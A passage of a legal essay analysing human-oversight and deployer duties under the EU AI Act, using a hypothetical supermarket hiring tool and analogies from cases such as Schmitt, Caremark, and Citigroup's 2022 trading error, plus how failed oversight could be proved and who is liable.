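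The judges also held that a certifier has a "duty to be alert", because it could not perform its function if it were free to do nothing when evidence pointed to a faulty product. Once evidence indicates that a device may not comply, the certifier must take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The judges left it to national law to determine whether patients could claim compensation.

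In routine conditions, the supervisor has to watch but has some freedom over how. A warning sign removes much of that freedom and can require the supervisor to use a power that was previously optional.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a supervisor who looks at very little will see few warning signs. The German appeal court had considered TÜV's announced visits sufficient because nobody suspected anything, but a manufacturer that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. New EU rules on medical devices, adopted two months after the judgment, require certifiers to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The legislature thus set a minimum for the first stage that the judges had been unwilling to read into the old text.

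### Anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance

Article 14(4)(a) covers both stages by requiring that the overseer be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The three terms overlap, but they can describe different problems with the supermarket chain's ranking tool. A dysfunction occurs if the tool cannot read scanned applications and scores them all at zero. An anomaly occurs if every applicant from one town lands in the bottom tenth one day, which may have an innocent explanation. Performance is unexpected if the tool runs smoothly but its highly ranked recruits turn out much worse than the software firm's instructions led the chain to expect.

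A recruiter who opens files one at a time might notice the zeros, but she would need figures for many applicants to spot the other two. The word "detecting" therefore makes the first stage more demanding than it was for TÜV, and a provider whose tool shows only individual scores would struggle to meet it.

The second stage falls mainly on the deployer, through its duty to suspend the tool under Article 26(5). The threshold for that duty is low, close to the one in Schmitt, where evidence that a product "may" not comply with the rules was enough.

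The certifier in Schmitt could respond in several ways, from asking for more information to withdrawing a certificate, and the directive required it to act proportionately. A court would probably expect something similar from the chain, rather than a shutdown after every odd result. One complaint from a rejected applicant should lead somebody to open the file, and five from applicants with foreign qualifications should lead somebody to compare how the tool scores that group with how it scores others. If the comparison confirms the pattern, or the software firm reports that an update mishandles foreign diplomas, the chain has reason to suspend the tool.

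It probably does not matter which employee received the warning. Article 26(5) refers to what the deployer has reason to consider, and the deployer is the whole company. If the complaints went to customer services but never reached the recruiter, the chain would have trouble arguing that it knew nothing.

The chain may also get less freedom in the first stage than TÜV did. The judges allowed certifiers an appropriate degree of discretion because the directive set strict requirements for their independence and scientific expertise, and a recruiter with two days of training has neither. Her employer could fairly reply that its tool needs less watching because it is less dangerous than an implant, but that is a weak reason to trust her judgment about how much watching is enough.

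### Directors who have to try

American company law is much more forgiving. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under the standard from Caremark (1996), directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith.

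Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries that killed three people. According to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving regular reports, and that its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The directors pointed to sanitation manuals, outside audits and compliance with government rules. The lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was challenging how well the monitoring worked, not whether there was any.

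The Delaware Supreme Court revived the claim because all that activity took place below the board, and the allegations supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to have food safety reported to them. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's statement that a board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put a reasonable system in place.

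Marchand partly closes the gap left by Schmitt, because a supervisor who arranges not to hear about problems can be liable for that alone. Executives can also face such claims if the problem falls within their own job. In a later case about the drug maker Teligent, the court let oversight claims proceed but dismissed those against the chief financial officer. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the court dismissed them because complying with the drug regulator's rules was not one of that officer's core responsibilities.

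The Caremark standard requires directors to try to oversee their company, but little more. On 13 August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the door plug that came off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The shareholders alleged that the board had ignored signs of systemic manufacturing problems. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*, the judge explained that even gross negligence is not enough to sustain such a claim. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that recurring safety concerns at the same company do not lower the standard.

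Blue Bell's case went to trial in early 2026, the first Caremark claim to get that far. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, but also reported that their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. No judgment has surfaced since.

Courts are lenient with directors for reasons that do not carry over to a software firm or supermarket chain facing a fine under the AI Act. Directors can owe damages personally, and courts worry about punishing them in hindsight for ordinary business risks. Delaware also lets companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness, which leaves only disloyal conduct to sue over.

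### What "reasonably" changes

Section 15(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC, the securities regulator, sanction a brokerage that has "failed reasonably to supervise" someone who breaks securities law. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a case against the brokerage AOC and its chief executive. An AOC employee gave an investment adviser inflated price quotes for mortgage-backed securities in exchange for a promise to send trades to AOC. AOC and its chief executive did not admit knowing about the scheme, and the SEC did not have to prove they did. It was enough that they had no policies or procedures reasonably designed to prevent and detect it.

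The statute also contains a defence with two parts. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have reasonably carried out the duties those procedures imposed, without reasonable cause to believe that people were not complying with them. Under the second part, a supervisor may rely on a sound routine until a warning sign suggests that it has broken down.

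Suppose the supermarket chain sends a manager a four-page report on the ranking tool every week. For five months, page four shows the tool rejecting women at twice the rate of men. The manager reads only page one and honestly believes that all is well. Under a Caremark-style standard she has done nothing wrong, because a reporting system existed and she did not knowingly ignore what it showed. Under a duty to supervise "reasonably", she has probably failed despite her honest belief, since a reasonable manager would read four pages about a tool used to decide who gets work.

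The table shows how both standards would apply to variations on these facts. Neither law covers hiring software, and the securities rule is written for violations committed by a person, not a program.

| What happened at the chain | Liable if the law requires bad faith? | Liable if the law requires reasonable supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody arranged for any report on the tool | Quite possibly, for not trying | Yes |
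| The manager never read page four and saw no problem | No | Probably |
| An analyst followed a sound procedure, but the pattern was too faint to find | No | Probably not, because of the procedures defence |
| An analyst emailed the manager about the women, and she deliberately ignored it | Probably | Yes |

In the second row, the outcome depends on the adverb, and this row probably describes most real failures of oversight. Few companies have no monitoring at all, and few managers knowingly let discrimination continue. Far more often, a company has set up a report that nobody reads properly.

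The AI Act seems much closer to the last column. It does not require bad faith, and it lists the intentional or negligent character of a breach among the factors for setting a fine, which suggests that a breach need not be intentional. Schmitt also required "all due diligence" from the certifier, a standard that concerns its conduct rather than its good faith. The Act has no written defence for sound procedures, but the Bulgarian data breach judgment and the Act's references to proportionality would probably lead a court to something similar, so that a company that followed a good routine would not be liable for every problem it missed.

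### The $444 billion typing error

The most detailed official account of failed monitoring concerns a mistaken trading order placed in 2022. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both fined Citigroup's London-based broker-dealer over the order in May 2024.

On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for share-index units instead of the box for dollars. This created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the software valued each unit at minus one. The one total the trader checked therefore read minus 58 million, which looked right, although other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

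At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without reading by clicking "Override soft warnings" once. The only other button was "Cancel all". The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader clicked to override, then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

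Automatic controls were the main limit on the damage. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders, and the trading system rejected another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells in small portions over the day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of that while the algorithm ran. By the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One European index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and the bank lost $48 million.

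Two Citigroup teams monitored trades in real time, and neither caught the error. The team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to colleagues who usually monitored clients' trades. Within six seconds, their screen received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The PRA found that the system showed the link to a single trader, but nobody escalated the alerts. Instead, the desk was phoning around the bank and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling.

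The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The rules Citigroup broke required it to take "reasonable care" to control its affairs, to have "effective" trading controls and to ensure its systems were "properly monitored". The FCA accepted that the breaches were negligent or inadvertent, but placed them at the fourth of its five levels of seriousness.

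Part of the PRA's case resembles the second stage in Schmitt. In August 2020, Citigroup's auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. After a smaller incident in 2018, the bank had recognised that its monitoring screen should rank alerts by size and risk. The PRA criticised the bank's controls repeatedly between 2018 and 2022. It called the failures "all the more egregious" because of these warnings, although it acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reviews identified.

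The case is a limited precedent for Article 14. Foot Anstey's *Citigroup issued with £61M fine for human error* notes that Citigroup did not dispute the findings, so no court tested them. The trading rules are also more specific than the AI Act; they require limits on order size, for example. And machines were supposed to catch a person's original mistake, whereas Article 14 is mostly concerned with people catching a machine's mistakes. The two monitoring teams compare better with the recruiter, since their job was to notice an automated system behaving strangely and get somebody to stop it.

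### Alert overload

The Citigroup notices suggest that more warnings do not make a tool safer to oversee or easier to defend in court. Both regulators treated the list of 711 warnings as a defect in the bank's controls. The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed" and wrote that a good one would let traders pause and reflect.

Suppose the ranking tool attaches three cautions to each of 400 applications and offers a button to dismiss them all. The firm could show a court 1,200 warnings, but the recruiter could not realistically use them to find an anomaly. A court that followed the regulators' approach would ask whether the tool put serious warnings first, separated them from trivial ones and gave a total where the total mattered. For example, a line reporting that the tool had rejected 90% of applicants over fifty would be more useful than all 1,200 warnings.

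Filtering is the natural remedy, but a deployer that hides low-priority alerts needs to check periodically what it is hiding. The filter used by Citigroup's second team removed nearly everything that mattered. Deployers also need to review their thresholds periodically. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%, and it did not review that setting until after the incident.

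Warnings that nobody reads can also make the deployer's position worse. Under a two-stage duty, an alert is a warning sign, and the chain's own system has recorded that it appeared. The chain could argue that the recruiter had too many alerts to notice the important one, but that would amount to admitting it had not given her adequate support.

### Who covers for the overseer?

The desk that should have watched the Citigroup order was understaffed, and one post had been vacant for a year. The FCA acknowledged that the bank had tried to fill the post but still found the monitoring inadequate. One would expect this result under a standard of effective monitoring, because a company that cannot find enough competent people can still run fewer automated processes, or slower ones.

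The chain's duty to assign competent and supported overseers would probably still apply when the recruiter is on holiday. Naming a deputy is not enough if the deputy normally does payroll and has never seen the tool's dashboard. Citigroup had a formal cover arrangement and handed over on time, but the people who took over were used to watching for something else. If no trained deputy is available, it would be safer to hold the rejections until the recruiter returns.

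### How fast is fast enough?

None of these authorities set a general response time. Citigroup's second team took about half an hour to send an email, which was too slow to stop an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. A person has plenty of time to react to a recruitment tool that holds its rejections for three days, but not to an AI agent that sends hundreds of messages an hour, unless the agent has automatic limits.

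An earlier incident at the same bank was even faster. In May 2021 a software fault made Citigroup's systems send an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange spotted the fault first. By the time Citigroup's staff finished cancelling the orders 18 minutes later, the system had generated 1,066,493 of them. The bank's own monitoring raised no alarm because the fault had also disabled the control that would have triggered one.

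For fast systems, a court would probably treat automatic limits as part of effective human oversight, as long as people check that the limits still work. If a system can do serious harm within seconds, a provider that relied only on a human to react would have a weak case under Article 14.

### A stop button that nobody dares to press

Financial rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. Article 14(4)(e) requires something similar for high-risk AI. But a supervisor may have a stop control and still struggle to use it. The Citigroup trader noticed a problem at 09:07 and needed several attempts to cancel the order, finishing at 09:10:30. The algorithm was still selling during those minutes, although the fines did not rest on the kill functionality rule.

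Fear and office politics can delay people as much as bad software can. In the 2021 incident, the technical team asked the trading desk for approval before cancelling the runaway orders. There may have been good reasons for that, and the PRA did not criticise it. But a recruiter who needs her manager's permission to pause the tool may decide not to ask in a week when the manager has promised to fill sixty vacancies.

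No known judgment deals with a stop control of this kind, so any answer is an inference. The software firm has probably complied if its button works, is easy to find and does not destroy the applications when pressed. The chain is in a worse position because, under Schmitt, a supervisor is in breach if it fails to use a power despite evidence that it should. Article 26(2) also requires that the overseer have authority, which a court could well read as authority she can exercise without risking her job. The chain could point to a written policy that lets her stop the tool, but an applicant would ask whether anyone had ever used it and what happened to them afterwards.

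The design of the control also affects when a supervisor steps in. Citigroup's trader could only override the soft warnings or cancel the entire basket. People hesitate to take a drastic step on a vague suspicion, so a recruiter whose only option is to halt hiring at every store will probably wait until she is certain. If she can pause one vacancy for an hour while a colleague checks the scores, she is more likely to act at the first warning sign, which is when Schmitt would require the chain to act.

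## How would a failure of oversight be proved?

Suppose the supermarket chain is hiring for Christmas and gives one recruiter a six-hour shift to review rejections proposed by the ranking tool. She handles 1,200 of them, one every 18 seconds on average, and overrides three, or 0.25%. A rejected applicant suspects that nobody looked at his application properly.

The evidence he needs depends on whom he accuses. An expert with a copy of the tool might be able to tell whether the software firm breached Article 14 without knowing anything about the recruiter's shift, because that question is mostly about the product. Whether the chain breached Article 26 depends on how it staffed and monitored the tool, and most of that evidence is in the chain's own files.

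### The tool, the instructions and the staff files

The interface is the easiest thing to examine. If the screen gives no reasons for a rejection, or an override never reaches the final list, a court can find a defect even if no recruiter ran into it. The expert needs the version in use at the time, because the firm may have updated the tool many times since. The firm's technical documentation helps here, because providers must keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18, as it appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act).

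A court can compare the chain's conduct with the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the accuracy that the deployer can expect, the human oversight measures and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. If the instructions call for at least a minute per file, spending 18 seconds departs from them. If they state that one rejection in twenty is wrong, the chain can hardly claim that it expected only three errors in 1,200. But that figure comes from the firm's own tests, which may have used a different kind of applicant. Also, "95% accurate" overall doesn't mean that 5% of the tool's rejections are wrong, since most of the errors may be among the people it recommends.

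Staffing records can help show whether the overseer had competence, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy profession's trade body, IAPP, criticises companies for assuming that an organisational chart is enough. It calls instead for a named reviewer, her decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The shift rota may be more revealing than any of these, because it can show that a manager gave one person 1,200 files, which is evidence of poor support however well she coped. A training certificate proves mainly that she attended. A judge could ask her to explain one of the system's scores to find out whether she understands them.

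### What 18 seconds and three overrides prove

An average of 18 seconds per applicant does not show how the recruiter divided her time. She might have spent five seconds on each of 1,100 applicants who plainly lacked a required licence, which would leave more than two and a half minutes for each of the other 100, or she might have spent about 18 seconds on everyone. Timestamps for individual files would distinguish the two, but they show only how long each file was open, not whether she was reading it.

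As with the 396 approvals out of 400, the override rate means little until the court knows how often the tool is wrong. Her log would look the same whether 5% or 0.25% of the tool's rejections were wrong. At 5%, she reviewed about 60 wrong rejections and caught at most three, so she missed at least 57. At 0.25%, there were only three, and she may have caught them all.

An expert could estimate the error rate separately by drawing 200 of the rejections at random and asking experienced recruiters to decide them again without seeing the scores. At a 5% error rate, the recruiters should find about ten mistakes, and at 0.25% they would most likely find none.

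This works well for mistakes that everyone recognises, such as a licence that the tool overlooked. It works less well when two good recruiters would disagree about who deserves an interview. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this as the lack of a clear ground truth. Its main example is fairness, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. An applicant who alleges discrimination would have to persuade the court to adopt a definition before anyone could count the errors.

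### Planting errors

A more direct method is to test the recruiter on mistakes that somebody has already identified. Suppose the expert adds 40 wrongly rejected applications to an ordinary queue, and she catches six, or 15%. With only 40 cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, but even at 30% she would miss most errors.

The result also changes what is likely to have happened during the original shift. A reviewer who catches 15% of errors has roughly one chance in 300 of catching three out of three, so the chain's account of a perfect review becomes hard to believe. The worst case, with 60 errors, doesn't fit very well either, because she should have caught about nine. Three correct overrides fit best with about 20 errors.

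| | 5% of rejections wrong | About 1.7% wrong | 0.25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in the shift | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Corrections to expect at a 15% catch rate | 9 | 3 | Probably none |
| Fewest errors she missed, given three overrides | 57 | 17 | 0 |

These rough estimates assume that her three overrides were right and that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones. A party that pays for the test has an incentive to choose easy errors or obscure ones. People also tend to concentrate when they know somebody is testing them, so a poor score in an announced test is stronger evidence than a good one.

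A court could reasonably conclude that oversight, as the chain ran it, let most errors of this kind through, but it could not yet say whose fault that was. Repeating the test with 300 files in the shift, which gives her 72 seconds for each, could show this. If she then catches 30 of the 40, the workload was probably the problem, and the chain is responsible for that. If she still catches only six, the screen or her training is the more likely cause. The test also does not prove that the applicant's own rejection was one of the errors.

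Langer and colleagues place methods of testing compliance on a range from checklists to tests like this one. A checklist might ask whether there is a stop button and whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to overtrust the system. It is cheap, but the chain could tick every item while its recruiter missed 34 errors out of 40. Testing needs people trained in experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a company must test again after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by testing where a checklist leaves doubt, though their position paper reports no experiment of its own. They also say that overseers should override accurately. The tester therefore has to count good recommendations that the recruiter wrongly rejected as well, because otherwise someone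 who overrode everything would score 40 out of 40.

They also warn that, in hindsight, a company could justify any oversight arrangement as the best possible one. A court might therefore give more weight to a test that the chain ran before the dispute, with a pass mark set in advance, than to one its lawyers commissioned afterwards. No court seems to have relied on a planted-error test of an AI overseer yet.

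### What the logs have to contain

The AI Act requires logs, but mostly for purposes other than proving oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list of what to log, which includes the identity of the people who verified a match. A recruitment tool that records "application 611 rejected, 14:03" may therefore comply even if its log doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the rejection, or who did.

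Article 19 requires the software firm to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the chain. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An applicant who learns about the tool in the eighth month may find that the chain has deleted the record of his rejection, while the design documents survive for years. He could argue that six months is only a minimum, and that the appropriate period for a hiring tool runs at least until the deadline for rejected applicants to sue.

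Even a complete log may not be enough to settle the legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out two conditions a record must meet to establish a fact such as "a human was able to intervene". The record must connect events to the relevant legal category, and it must capture the relation between events on which the answer depends.

Suppose the log of a recruiter's hiring tool reads "user 17, approve, 14:02:49" and "rejection sent, 14:03:07". To show that a human could have intervened, the log must also show that user 17 was a person with authority to override the tool at that moment, and that the tool was holding the message until she acted. The same two entries could appear if the message was already in an outgoing queue that she couldn't reach, in which case nobody could have stopped the rejection.

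The problem is worse with AI agents. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents ends up in the messages, and a log that lists only the agents' actions doesn't show whether it did. Making the log tamper-proof would not help, because it never recorded that information.

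Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary. A record that has both can still be false or incomplete. The criterion also leaves out questions about patterns, such as fairness and non-discrimination, so it would help show whether the recruiter could have stopped one rejection but not whether her oversight protected women as a group. In a planned experiment, three panels of experts will try to answer the same questions. One panel will use a bare log, the second a log with relations added, and the third a log with both features. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is wrong or trivial. The July 2026 version of the paper reports no results.

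Courts can also consider evidence beyond a single log. A witness can explain what user 17 was allowed to do, and an engineer can explain the queue. This is a good reason not to treat the criterion as a rule of evidence. But testimony helps less when an agent takes hundreds of actions an hour, because no witness will remember how any two of them were connected.

### Does a duty to oversee include a duty to keep records?

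If the chain has no record of who reviewed what, the applicant may argue that it should have kept one. His best authority is a case about working hours, CCOO v Deutsche Bank (C-55/18). A Spanish trade union wanted the bank to record how long its staff worked each day. The bank replied that Spanish law required it to record only overtime. The Spanish court pointed out that 53.7% of overtime hours in Spain went unrecorded.

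EU working time law limited hours and guaranteed rest, but it had no general rule that employers must record daily hours. The Court of Justice of the European Union inferred one, according to its press release on the judgment, *Member States must require employers to set up a system* (2019). It held that EU countries must make employers set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system for measuring each worker's daily hours. Without such a system, nobody could reliably establish how long a person had worked, and workers would find it excessively difficult, if not impossible in practice, to enforce their rights. National law could determine the form of the records.

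The same reasoning can easily be applied to the recruiter. If nobody can establish which rejections she reviewed, neither the applicant nor an authority can check whether the oversight was effective. A company that oversees nothing is then safer than one that keeps honest records of mediocre oversight.

The chain has a good reply, though. The working time rules did not deal with daily records at all, whereas the AI Act has several provisions on logs and requires reviewers' names only for biometric matches. A court that required reviewers' names everywhere would override a choice the legislature seems to have made. Each worker also has a Charter right to limits on working time, while Article 14 does not expressly give anyone a right to have their application overseen. Finally, the 2019 judgment required governments to legislate, but under the AI Act the court would impose an unwritten duty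 directly on companies that can be fined for breaching it.

So the Court of Justice will probably not infer a separate duty to record human review, but it could reach much the same result by reading Article 12 broadly. Logging must cover events relevant to the deployer's monitoring, and few events seem more relevant than an override or an emergency stop. On that reading, the software firm would have to make the tool capable of recording these events, and the chain would have to keep the logs.

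A duty to keep records would not settle what a judge should infer when they are missing. In a later case, Loredas (C-531/23), a Spanish court held that a domestic worker had not proved her hours and could not rely solely on her employers' failure to produce daily records. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisation of working time* (2024) reports the Court's ruling that domestic employers must also have a recording system. For AI oversight, missing records should weaken the chain's case most under the GDPR, which requires it to demonstrate its own compliance, as the Bulgarian tax agency had to after it was hacked.

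Hours are also much easier to record than attention. Even a perfect record of the recruiter's shift would show the 1,200 files, the 18 seconds and the three overrides, but the court would still need to know how many errors she had missed.

### Getting the evidence from the company

Public authorities are well placed to obtain these records. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the software firm must demonstrate that its system conforms to the Act and give the authority access to any logs the firm controls. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. The applicant has no such rights under these provisions. Product liability law has its own presumptions for claimants who lack evidence, but outside that field he would depend mainly on national court procedure and the GDPR.

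The GDPR route depends on the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk, but the information the credit agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

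The agency also relied on trade secrecy. The judges held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. They also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The same procedure applies to other people's data, which may matter more for proving a failure of oversight. The recruiter's error rate is visible only across many applications, and the other applicants have privacy rights. So does the recruiter, because a log of her clicks is her personal data. The judges drew on Norra Stockholm Bygg (C-268/21, 2023), in which a party to a Swedish building dispute wanted to see a contractor's staff register to check the hours it had billed. They held in that case that a national court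 can look at such data itself before deciding whether the other side may have some or all of it. A judge in the applicant's case could handle the recruiter's log in the same way.

But the right to an explanation covers how the software used the applicant's data, and covers little about how carefully the recruiter checked the result. It also applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the chain could refuse to explain because a recruiter reviewed every rejection. The applicant would then need evidence of the recruiter's 18-second reviews to obtain the explanation. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court expected the company to show that its human review was real. If other courts do not follow it, employers could rely on a cursory review to withhold the explanation that might expose it.

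### Can a court ask the overseer what she was thinking?

In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can usually demand documents and sworn testimony from a private company. Government decision-makers have more protection from such demands because of a long dispute over what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The Secretary of Agriculture had to hold a "full hearing" before setting their rates, and the agents claimed he had never properly considered the evidence.

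In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Secretary's description of his procedure was not conclusive. He then answered written questions and testified. His answers showed that he had read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, but had only dipped into the thousands of pages of testimony to get its drift. He had accepted findings drafted by his subordinates, with a few changes to the rates.

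The lawyers then had an argument that would also fit the recruiter's case. The government argued that the Secretary had shown independent judgment by altering three of the most important items in the draft schedule. The agents replied that changing a few rates did not prove he had weighed the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court cancelled the order because the agents had never had a fair chance to see the government's claims and answer them. The justices therefore did not have to decide how much reading was enough.

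When the dispute returned to court, the agents questioned the Secretary again. This time, in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have let them ask how he had arrived at the rates, or about the "manner and extent" of his study of the record. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court said such questions may be allowed where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where officials made no formal findings that a court could review.

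Suppose a state benefits agency uses a similar tool, and an official signs 1,200 refusals in a shift. A claimant would probably struggle to question her about how she read each file. Whether the claimant could use her log is less clear. The agency would argue that 18 seconds per file is the "extent" of her study, which the 1941 ruling shields from inquiry. The claimant would reply that the ruling spared officials from cross-examination about their reasoning, whereas the timestamps already exist and nobody has to testify. A planted-error test would be easier to defend than the log, because it measures what the arrangement catches without examining why she approved any particular refusal.

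The Morgan rule does not protect a supermarket's recruiter. In an American lawsuit, the applicant's lawyer could question her under oath about what she did with the applicant's file, but she is unlikely to remember it after handling 1,200 files.

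## Who answers for failed oversight, and who can bring the case?

Suppose the rejected applicant from the Christmas shift can prove that the recruiter spent 18 seconds on each file and missed most of the tool's errors. He still has to decide whom to blame and find an authority or court that will act on his evidence. The AI Act is fairly detailed about who owes which duty, but it gives people in his position few rights of their own.

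### What the provider and the deployer each owe

Broadly, the software firm answers for the design of the tool, and the supermarket chain answers for the people and organisation around it. Article 14(3) gives the firm some control over this division, because it can build an oversight measure into the tool or identify one for the chain to carry out. Suppose the firm knows that its tool undervalues foreign qualifications. It could make the tool hold the affected rejections for a second look, and it would answer if the hold failed. It could also tell the chain in the manual to check those rejections by hand. The chain would answer if nobody checked them, because Article 26(1) requires it to take appropriate measures to follow the instructions.

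The firm that supplies the system cannot leave every oversight measure to the deployer. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, a measure left to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and an instruction to have a statistician present on every shift is unlikely to be appropriate for a supermarket. A manual also cannot make up for a screen with no way to override a ranking.

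A chain with an overworked recruiter will probably cite Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. In the European Commission's published text, however, that freedom is "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The chain can therefore choose who checks and when, but it would struggle to argue that the paragraph lets it skip the checks.

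| What went wrong | Who probably answers under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The screen shows a score and no reasons | The software firm |
| The instructions call for a minute per file, and the rota allows 18 seconds | The chain |
| The instructions are silent on workload, and the rota allows 18 seconds | Both, the firm for leaving out a necessary measure and the chain for poor support |
| The rota follows the instructions, but after four hours the recruiter is too tired to notice errors | Unclear |

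The tired recruiter's case is awkward because her tiredness and the screen's layout both contribute to the missed errors, so each company can argue that it did its part. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the causes of automation bias do not match the Act's division of duties. They mention testing candidates for the bias before appointing an overseer, a precaution only the chain can take. If the firm protects itself by designing a tool that encourages overrides, the bad overrides harm the chain and the wrongly treated applicants.

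A fine doesn't depend on which company was the main cause, because each owes its own duty and both can be in breach over the same shift. The gap exists only if neither company breached its duty, and a court could narrow it by reading "necessary support" in Article 26(2) to include breaks, whatever the manual says. The chain can also shift some responsibility to the firm by reporting what it learns, as Article 26(5) requires where relevant. If the chain reports that recruiters stop noticing errors after four hours, the firm would struggle to justify leaving its instructions unchanged.

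### When a deployer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer may then have the provider's duties as well as its own.

A company can easily change a system's purpose by accident. If a store manager pastes job applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them, the chain has arguably turned the chatbot into a recruitment tool. The chain would then owe the design duties in Article 14 for a product that it cannot redesign. The 2026 amendments list the help that the original provider must give, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it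 has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A line in the chatbot's terms could be enough, and the chain would still owe all of the duties.

A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If the chain's IT department removed the panel of reasons to make the screen load faster, that would probably qualify, and the chain itself would have to answer for the missing reasons.

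The software firm may in turn depend on suppliers, such as the developer of the language model that reads the CVs. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, observes that AI value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. A hiring agent might combine one company's model, another's search software and a consultant's settings. A court would have to decide who the provider is before asking whether anyone had designed the oversight properly.

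### The person at the screen

None of these duties falls on the recruiter herself. Article 99 provides for fines against "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain. She is not a deployer, because she uses the tool under her employer's authority.

The human operator may still take the blame in other ways. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it.

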